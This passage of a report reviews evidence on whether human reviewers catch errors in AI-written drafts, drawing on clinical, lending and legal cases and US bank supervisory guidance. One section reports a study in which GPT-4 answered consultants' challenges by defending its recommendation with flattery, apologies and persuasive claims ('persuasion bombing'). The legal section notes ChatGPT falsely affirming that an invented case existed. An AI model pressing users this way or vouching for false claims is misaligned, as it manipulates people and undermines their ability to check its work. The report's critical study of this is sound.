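| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because the second group received it in only three of the six cases and had correct advice in the rest. If both groups did equally well on the cases with correct advice, the loss on the other three averaged 28 points, twice the overall loss of 14.

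By the same reasoning, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice (76.1% is the average of 90.5% and 61.7%). This is not a detection rate, because some physicians may never have seen the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The 62% includes correct diagnoses by physicians who ignored ChatGPT as well as by those who read its wrong advice and rejected it.

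The trial also had no group working without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. It does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that compared AI-assisted with unaided work. The review reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because someone who is right half the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right. Ten times the odds would raise that person's accuracy from 50% to about 91%. An AI system that is usually right could therefore improve decisions overall while making its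 errors harder for people to catch.

Radiologists have shown a much larger effect than Qazi's physicians, though with an AI system that the researchers had made up. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. They saw a suggested rating for each one and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives these results:

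| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They could not look up the correct rating, whereas a mortgage reviewer can check the contract.

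Experience also made a difference in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and the gain was much smaller when the model's output was biased. A bank that gives AI drafts to its newest staff may therefore see the largest improvement in their work but also run the largest risk from a wrong draft. Specialists are likely to be better reviewers, even if the tool does little for their own work.

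According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the fluency of LLM text could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Fluent text is not necessary for the bias, since the radiologists deferred to a bare number on a scale. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in confident prose and as a plain label, and compare how often they accepted it.

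### Asking the model whether it is sure

An employee who doubts a draft may ask the model about it. Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responds to such questions. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the replies to consultants who questioned the model's recommendation.

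The replies generally defended the original recommendation more strongly instead of correcting it. After a first challenge, they included more statistics in its favour. After further challenges, they included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and then a widening mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. One reply to a consultant began, "You are correct in your assessment". The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

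Stackpole's (2026) Harvard Business Review article, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The two figures would be consistent if 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the model's answers, but neither article explains the difference.

The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 responded when people challenged it, but much weaker evidence of whether people gave in. Walsh does not report how often consultants accepted wrong answers, or compare them with consultants who checked the figures outside the chat. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That claim is broader than the evidence supports, because reviewers can check the model's work without relying on the model.

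The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may respond differently. He doubts that the task had a correct answer. If both brands were reasonable investments, a model that kept arguing for one of them was not necessarily wrong.

Whether or not these objections hold, a bank reviewer does better to check the source document than to question the model. Suppose the mortgage reviewer asks, "Are you sure the fee is 1%?" The model generates its reply from the same contract and draft, so it can pick the wrong row again and add a persuasive paragraph defending it. Even a correct reply would leave her with two conflicting answers from one source. Opening the contract takes about as long as the conversation and shows her the correct fee.

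### Training, warnings and ratings

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to train staff to recognise a model's persuasive tactics, which is another untested proposal.

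The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the JRC experiment, users of the generic model knew that it might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices. No group used the same model without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment with loan officers in which a more general encouragement to think critically seems to have worked.

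A warning about a particular answer gives the reviewer more information than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which two groups, totalling 72 AI-trained physicians, diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families.

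Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the entire gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points per case. That would be roughly half the 28-point loss implied by the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

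A bank should be careful about copying the traffic light. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so either might account for most of the gain. The ratings also came from LLM judges, which may recognise planted errors more easily than natural ones. A green light on a letter with the wrong fee gives the reviewer another reason not to check the contract.

### Explanations and sources

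An explanation lets a reviewer check the reasoning behind an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had people answer factual questions with the help of an LLM. Explanations made them rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong.

In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items either unaided or with different kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters.

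The analysis reports effects as changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct label. For example, if unaided raters labelled 70% of these items correctly, their odds would be 70 to 30, or 2.33. A coefficient of −0.768 would multiply those odds by e^−0.768, or 0.46, giving odds of 1.08 and an accuracy of about 52%.

| Help from a model that was wrong | Coefficient | Accuracy, if unaided raters score 70% |
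|---|---|---|
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | −0.768 | 52% |
| The same, plus the model's confidence | −0.636 | 55% |
| Judgement and confidence | −0.356 | 62% |
| Judgement alone, or help without a judgement | −0.343 to −0.172 | 62% to 66% (not significantly different from 70%) |

The effects of −0.356 and −0.343 are almost the same size, so little separates the significant result from the non-significant one. But the two fullest presentations of a wrong answer did the most harm. If this also holds in banks, a system that shows a credit analyst the relevant pages of the accounts would be safer than one that also presents an argument for a conclusion about them.

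Researchers disagree about how harmful explanations are in general. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues report experiments and argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

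The two views are compatible if some explanations are easier to check than others. Suppose the mortgage draft comes with the note "The fee follows the schedule in the customer's contract". This sounds reassuring but gives the reviewer nothing to test. If the note instead reads "The loan is in its fifth year, so the fee is 1%", she can check it against the start date on her screen. If the loan began three and a half years ago, she will see the error. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were consistent or there were none.

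In the same research, providing sources worked better than providing explanations. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. A reviewer who opens a source can find that it does not support the draft.

Links to sources are still likely to help with only some errors. If the mortgage draft links to the fee schedule, the reviewer can see all five rows and look for the right one. A link does not help with the savings account opened under older terms, where the answer is wrong but matches its source, or with omissions, which have no source to link to.

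### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt people before they can accept an AI answer. The simplest makes reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The experiment used simple recommendations, not long passages of text.

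*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested a task closer to a bank reviewer's work. Participants received a plan and a draft that an AI system had written and judged whether they contained errors, which only some did. The researchers counted both the faulty drafts that participants accepted and the sound ones they needlessly doubted or corrected.

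One group did an exercise about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another did a "what if" exercise, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately, followed by the group that did both exercises, the group that did neither, and the "what if" group. Few of the differences in how often people accepted faulty drafts were statistically significant. A bank cannot conclude that "what if" questions do harm, but it has no reason to think that more exercises are better, since adding the "what if" exercise to the assumptions exercise did not improve accuracy.

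For the mortgage letters, it is easy to have the reviewer decide first. She reads the contract and enters the percentage before the draft appears, and the software compares the two figures. Suppose she misreads 3% of contracts and the AI gets 200 of 10,000 drafts wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will misread the contract in about six of those 200 cases, so at most about six wrong fees will get through. Her misreadings will also cause the software to stop about 294 correct drafts, which somebody will have to check again. The result will be worse if the same confusing contracts mislead both her and the model.

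For longer texts, the method can take more time than the AI saves. An adviser who had to write her own summary of a client meeting before reading the AI's would not need the AI's. She could instead note the two or three facts that matter most, such as the £40,000 the client will need for university fees, and then check whether the summary contains them. This applies the same principle in less time, but it needs its own test before a bank relies on it.

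Every remedy also needs a test on correct drafts, in case it only makes reviewers reject more drafts, good and bad. The auditors who discounted a specialist's good advice and the bank staff who earned nothing extra from an accurate model show that people can also doubt too much.

### From the experiment to the bank

Researchers who plant errors know exactly which answers are wrong, unlike most banks. But several features of the experiments make it risky to assume their numbers would hold in a bank.

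Errors were far more common in the experiments than they should be in a bank. Half of the recommendations given to Qazi's second group were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions shown to the radiologists after the first ten. In the two example banks, 2% of drafts are wrong. Because of the prevalence effect, bank reviewers might miss a larger share of errors than people in the experiments did. They also have longer to start trusting the AI. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas a mortgage reviewer sees 49 correct drafts on average for each wrong one.

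The sessions were short: the physicians in Qazi's study worked for 75 minutes. That is not long enough to show how a reviewer behaves late on a Friday with 60 letters in the queue, or for reviewers to learn which errors the system tends to make. A reviewer who has twice caught the model using the wrong row of a fee table will check the row first. The experiments may therefore overstate how well tired reviewers do and understate how well experienced ones do.

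Mistakes also had no lasting consequences for participants. The medical cases were fictitious, and the JRC's bankers had only a few euros at stake. An employee who might have to explain a wrong letter to her manager has more reason to check it, but if the manager also counts her letters per hour, she has a reason to hurry. The experiments included neither pressure, so they cannot show which is stronger.

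The difficulty of checking may matter more than any of these differences. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A fee in a contract is much easier to check than a diagnosis, so a mortgage reviewer with access to the contract should do better than Qazi's physicians. A credit officer who must notice that a draft omits a note on page 80 of the accounts has a task more like the physicians'.

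A bank can therefore reasonably expect wrong AI drafts to mislead some competent staff, including trained and experienced ones. The experiments do not provide a detection rate that the bank could use in its risk assessment, but they do give it better reason to try some remedies, such as links to sources and questions about assumptions, than others.

A bank can try these remedies on its own staff. To test whether a link to the right page of the contract helps reviewers catch wrong fees, it could plant 200 such errors in the review queue over several months and show the link on a random half of them and a random half of the ordinary drafts. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors without the link and 75 of the 100 with it, the estimated improvement would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28. The bank would have good evidence that the link helps, but only a rough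 idea of how much. It could also compare how often reviewers changed correct drafts with and without the link, to see whether the link made them better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones or only more suspicious.

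## What records of deployed systems and known failures show

Unlike most experiments, records of real work cover months and involve people with queues, targets and customers. Lending offers the best records because researchers can use whether a borrower eventually repaid to compare the model's advice with what the lender did. The systems in these studies predict how borrowers will behave and do not write text, so overriding one means disagreeing with a forecast rather than removing a false statement, as a mortgage reviewer does when correcting a fee.

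Researchers also have to judge overrides across many loans, because the outcome of one loan can't show whether the officer or the model assessed the risk better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default, and five default. The forecast was accurate, but an officer who had wanted to refuse one of those five would look wiser than the model, perhaps by luck.

### Suppliers with a slider

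*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested whether lenders do better with more freedom to depart from a machine's advice. The lenders were trade creditors, firms that let business customers pay later for goods. The working-paper version, *Machine + Man* (2019), describes the design in detail. All 428 lenders used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer's chance of paying on time and recommended a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half gained an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the limit if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

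The main measure was the share of money owed that went from current to overdue by the following month. Over the next two months, lenders with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the others. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Most of the gain came from private companies without social media accounts, about which a model can find little public information. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with such accounts.

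Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider did worse on late payment, but their total orders grew 68% more than the other group's. A supplier may knowingly accept a slow payer to win a sale, so some apparently bad judgements about risk may have been commercial choices.

The experiment compares more discretion with less, because the average loan already differed from the recommended limit by 62% before the slider appeared. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

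### Loan officers who overrule the model

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the decision and writes down the reasons. The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

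| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

On average, the officers earned the company about CNY 1,000 more per loan than the AI's terms would have, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. The average may overstate the officers' contribution because nobody lent on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under them. The officers also approved 27% more credit per loan. Their profit comes to roughly 8.1% of approved credit, against 9.5% for the AI's terms. Whether the officers added value therefore depends on what else the company could have done with the extra money.

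In the study, officers helped more when their notes recorded information that was not easily available to the model, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They helped less when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around national holidays. These are correlations, but because cases were assigned at random, it is unlikely that some officers got harder ones.

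In July 2024 the company began judging officers explicitly on the quality of their loans. Afterwards, personal ties and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more. A bank that changes how it rewards its reviewers should also expect side effects.

Which recommendations officers override matters more than how often they override the model. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Evaluators who could see them did not disagree much more often, but they chose their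 disagreements better because they noticed when the factors did not fit together. They turned away fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones, an improvement that the override rate alone would hardly have shown.

Evidence from other lending records is mixed on whether human review improves decisions. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly selects some borrowers for human review. *Second Opinions* finds that these borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles, and that the increases helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's own forecast. In a randomised experiment on car loans, however, *Rise of the Machines* finds that an algorithm working alone earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm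 on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

According to *When Models Fail* (2025), automated car-loan underwriting performed substantially worse during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the data behind it became less reliable.

These results are compatible if people do better than the model when they have information it lacks, and worse when they reprocess the same data less consistently. For AI drafts, the mortgage contract can supply that extra information. A reviewer who sees only the draft is closer to the underwriters whom the algorithm outperformed.

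In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, an experiment with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality. This eases the concern that bankers would make the advice worse through needless changes, but it provides little evidence of whether they catch errors, since a banker who approved everything unread would also leave the quality unchanged. Customers were more likely to follow advice when a banker had been involved, so an error the banker missed could do more harm than the same error from a machine alone.

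### Drafts accepted, edited and rejected

Banks that publish results from generative AI in daily use mostly report time saved. NatWest Group reports in *being a trusted partner for tomorrows banking through technology* that automated call summaries and simpler complaint responses saved more than 70,000 hours in its retail business. Like the time savings reported from Hong Kong's sandbox, this figure does not show whether staff catch errors.

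AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a NatWest pilot of a tool that suggests answers to call-centre staff. NatWest monitored the tool with automatic reports, so staff did not have to evaluate it by hand after every call. But a report on the quality of the suggestions does not show whether staff noticed the bad ones. Naik and colleagues' AI agent, which checks suspicious-activity narratives in live use, has the same limit because it grades the drafts and not the investigators.

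The planned trial *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* will compare, according to its registration, whether loan officers follow their AI assistant when it is more accurate and ignore it when it is less accurate. The results could show whether they can tell good advice from bad, though the advice is about credit risk.

In a study outside banking, *Send to which account?* (2025), an AI system proposed 2,760 replies to scammers, and the people supervising it sent 1,905 of them (69%) unchanged. The paper uses this acceptance rate as a proxy for the quality of the replies. But a wrong detail in a message to a scammer harms nobody, so the people sending the replies had little reason to check for errors.

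*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) covers 94,209 messages that counsellors sent while using a drafting tool between March and October 2025. Counsellors substantially rewrote the draft in 27,778 cases, or 29.5%. The remaining 70.5% appears to include both drafts that they rejected outright and drafts that they sent with little or no change, so it would be a mistake to read it as an acceptance rate.

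The study's definition of a substantial edit would also exclude the corrections a bank cares about most. It uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how far two texts share words and short phrases, and treats anything above 0.9 as no real change. If the mortgage reviewer corrected only the percentage and the amount in a 100-word letter, the score would be about 0.95, so the software would record no substantial edit even though she had prevented a £1,500 mistake. The researchers had a language model sort the larger edits into types, such as more empathy, fewer questions or less specific wording, but the named types did not include correcting a false statement.

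The fullest record of people growing used to such a tool comes from a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible computer break-ins. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that gathers the evidence and drafts the report. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts, and others also used the agent for the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused the agent's output in the closing report.

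Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts reused drafts mainly because the evidence was easy to verify. The agent laid it out as an analyst would, and later versions included screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Analysts also became more comfortable trusting the output as they adapted the agent's instructions to their own habits. That trust may have been justified, since the drafts could have improved and become quicker to check, but analysts may also have checked less. Most security alerts are harmless, so an analyst who signed every draft with a "harmless" verdict would seldom be wrong. Only an independent re-check of the closed alerts could show whether the trust was justified.

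Banks could at least record reviewers' choices more precisely. In the Alibaba customer-service system studied in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents can send a suggestion with one click, copy and revise it, or ignore it and write their own reply, so the researchers can distinguish access to the tool from use of it. Such a record still would not measure reviewers' detection rate, and neither do the other figures on drafts. Reviewers at both example banks accept 97% of drafts, but those at bank A catch six times as many errors as those at the other.

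### Failures that outsiders found

No bank appears to have published a detailed account of an AI-written error that got past its reviewers and reached a customer. The best-documented cases come from professional firms, where the text was public or an opponent had a reason to check it.

#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

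Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He told the Associated Press that he became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague, because he had never heard of it and its title was outside her field. Neither Deloitte nor the department appears to have said publicly who checked the references. A reviewer without Rudge's knowledge would probably not have suspected the book, but could have searched for it in a library catalogue.

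In October, the department published a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even so, readers had lost some of the means to check those recommendations.

#### A brief that passed through two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case against an insurer, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked it into a brief without knowing where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two referred to cases that do not exist.

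Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, discovered the problem. He wrote in his order that the brief had almost persuaded him, and that he looked up the cases to learn more about them. When he asked about two he could not find, the firms filed a revised brief without them, but it still contained other false citations. He rejected the briefs, denied the request they supported and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

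A bank can make the same two mistakes. If one employee prepares a credit file with AI and another approves it, each may assume the other has checked the figures. When a false figure is reported, the reviewer may correct only that figure and leave other errors in place. The reviewer has to check the rest of the document against its sources as well.

#### A signature after a read for style

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case, a second lawyer failed to catch invented cases in a court filing. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for legal research and included the cases in the filing, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed. According to the judge's 2023 decision, LoDuca had read the filing for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was.

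The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two opposing lawyers and their firm, which arranged training on AI. Training might help, but LoDuca could have caught the error without understanding language models, by looking up the cases. Nobody could tell from his signature that he had not done so.

### Why known failures do not give a failure rate

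These cases became public because someone outside the firm checked the text and reported the errors. The number of known failures therefore depends on how many AI-written documents firms issue, what share still contain errors after review, and what share of those outsiders expose.

Firms with the same number of public failures can have very different error rates. For example, one firm might issue 10,000 such documents a year, of which 1% are wrong, and outsiders might expose one in 100 of the wrong ones. Another might issue 100, of which 10% are wrong, and outsiders might expose one in ten of the wrong ones. Each firm would have one public failure a year, although a document from the second would be ten times as likely to be wrong. Successful reviews are even harder to count, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public record of the error.

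Public cases also over-represent errors that strangers can check. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a cited case does not exist, and checking is part of an opposing lawyer's job. Only someone with the customer's contract can spot a wrong fee for repaying a mortgage, and the customer usually has no reason to doubt the bank's letter. If a meeting summary omits the £40,000 a client needs for university fees, a stranger has no false reference to look up. The shortage of public cases from banks is therefore weak evidence that their reviewers do better than lawyers or consultants.

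A bank's list of known errors has the same bias if it comes mainly from complaints. The bank can see how strong that bias is by recording who found each error after approval and how they found it.

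## What bank supervisors say about human review

Unlike researchers and journalists, bank supervisors' examiners can read a bank's internal records and interview its staff, so they could discover long before a case becomes public that reviewers are missing errors. But supervisors publish little of what they find in individual banks. Most of their documents describe what examiners should look for or what banks should have in place.

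The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described banks' use of AI in general terms in its spring 2026 report on risks. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks were using generative AI and AI agents mainly to raise productivity and improve customers' experience. The OCC supported this "measured approach", with human oversight kept as part of the work. This description covers banks whose reviewers check the AI's work closely as well as banks whose reviewers approve it unread.

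### American guidance in 2026

For 15 years, American banks managed their models under guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC (2026) calls the new approach risk-based and withdraws several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker.

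A bank therefore had federal guidance for a model that predicts whether a customer will repay his mortgage, but none written for an LLM that tells him what early repayment costs. However, the agencies recognised that banks' existing risk management should inform their controls over the excluded systems, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out.

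The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate AI in a bank's ordinary business. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, and the OCC (2026) applies it to everything previously called artificial intelligence, regardless of capability, including a modest tool for drafting letters. The framework's sixteen topics focus mainly on generative AI and agents because the April guidance deals with other models.

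The framework is not binding on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that examiners may still refer to it when they visit a bank, which is why several law firms advise their clients to read it. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had published its own framework for state examiners in September.

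The OCC used AI to prepare the document and notes, "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." Many banks could add the same sentence to their AI-drafted letters. Readers can tell from it that someone reviewed the text, but not what the reviewer checked it against or how many mistakes the reviewer found.

### Two kinds of oversight and four tiers

Like the FSB, the OCC distinguishes between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. In on-the-loop oversight, the person monitoring the system needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An employee who sees a chatbot's conversations only the next morning would not meet this definition, because by then it is too late to intervene.

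How closely people should be involved depends on the possible consequences, how much the system does by itself, whether its actions can be undone, and the volume of work. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out in detail:

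| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself; high impact; hard or impossible to undo | Payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly with a human on the loop, or weighs heavily in decisions | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers started by an agent; handling of money-laundering alerts |
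| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions with a mandatory human in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; under full human control; no exposure of customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from). The OCC gives no formula for combining them and no fixed set of controls for each tier. The same kind of tool can also fall into different tiers. Help with writing code is normally in Tier 4, but moves to Tier 2 when it changes a bank's internal code or access to its data.

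The mortgage letter from the earlier example is hard to assign to a tier. It goes to a customer, like the messages in Tier 2, but an employee has to approve it first, as in Tier 3. Whether its effects can be reversed depends on what the customer does. The bank can correct the letter the next day, but it can't undo the sale if the customer has already sold a house because of it.

A bank might choose Tier 3 because it has a reviewer, but that is safe only if the reviewer catches errors. At bank B, 180 of the 200 wrong drafts still reach customers, so its letters need almost as much caution as letters that an AI system sends by itself. If the bank puts them in a lower tier and so tests them less, it is less likely to discover that its reviewer misses most errors.

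Crowell & Moring also notes that banks' risk assessments rely on human oversight, and warns that banks may need to provide evidence of that oversight. A bank could choose a risk tier as if nobody reviewed the output, then lower the tier only when it has evidence of what its reviewers catch.

### What a reviewer needs

The OCC's tests of a reviewer concern her expertise, information, capacity and authority. As Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, authority includes the power to reject or change an output and to pause or stop the system. For the mortgage team, an examiner could turn the tests into these requests:

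| Test | What it means for a mortgage letter | What an examiner could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The reviewer knows which row of the fee table applies | Her answers on a few old contracts |
| Information | She can open the customer's contract | Her access rights, and a log of the contracts she opened |
| Capacity | She has time to read it | The number of letters per reviewer per day |
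| Authority | She can hold the letter back without permission | Letters she rejected, and what happened to them |

Lawyers differ on how strictly to read these tests. The National Law Review writes that a reviewer "must" have all four, while Greenberg Traurig writes that the reviewer "may need" them. Greenberg Traurig's wording is closer to the OCC's language elsewhere in the framework, where higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight. It also fits the framework better because the framework sets no enforceable standards.

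Capacity is the easiest of the four to check from outside. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", and Greenberg Traurig reports a related concern that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 mortgage letters a month and a reviewer needs at least a minute to open the right contract for each one. That alone takes about 167 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 150 hours a month, so one person approving all the letters cannot be checking every fee. An examiner can work this out from the staff list and the monthly volume without reading the letters. Three reviewers would have enough time, but the calculation would not show whether they check the fees.

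The FSB lists incentive alongside ability and authority, but neither law firm's account of the four tests includes it. An examiner trying to understand a review should therefore also ask how the bank sets reviewers' targets and bonuses.

### Evidence that the review works

Besides asking for a suitable person, the OCC includes Assurance among the framework's six pillars and defines it as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". The OCC counts human review as a control, so this should include evidence about the reviewers. This is close to what auditors mean by operating effectiveness.

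The framework leaves the choice of evidence open. Greenberg Traurig mentions adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the use of an LLM as a judge. Both help measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not how often reviewers catch them.

Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. These records can do so only if the bank also knows which drafts were wrong. Steptoe's list of material that a bank might show an examiner includes risk assessments, test results, procedures for escalation and overrides, and records of incidents. A bank could provide all of this without showing how many errors its reviewers missed. An examiner would learn more by asking for an independent re-check of a few hundred approved letters, or for the results of the last test with planted errors.

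An average error rate can hide the most serious errors. Morrison Foerster report that, under the framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose a bank's limit is one error in every 100 letters sent, and its re-checks find 80 errors in 9,700 letters. The bank is within its limit, even if 79 of the errors are small mistakes in fees and the other is a letter telling a customer to skip a payment he owes. The bank would have to count serious errors separately and set a stricter limit for them.

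According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC also singles out hallucinations about "fees, rates, account status, or policies", like the error in the mortgage letter. It suggests that banks limit what a system may state automatically, require verification where the impact is higher, and correct mistakes promptly. Using an LLM does not change a bank's legal duties, so the bank is as responsible for a wrong fee in an AI draft as for one an employee typed.

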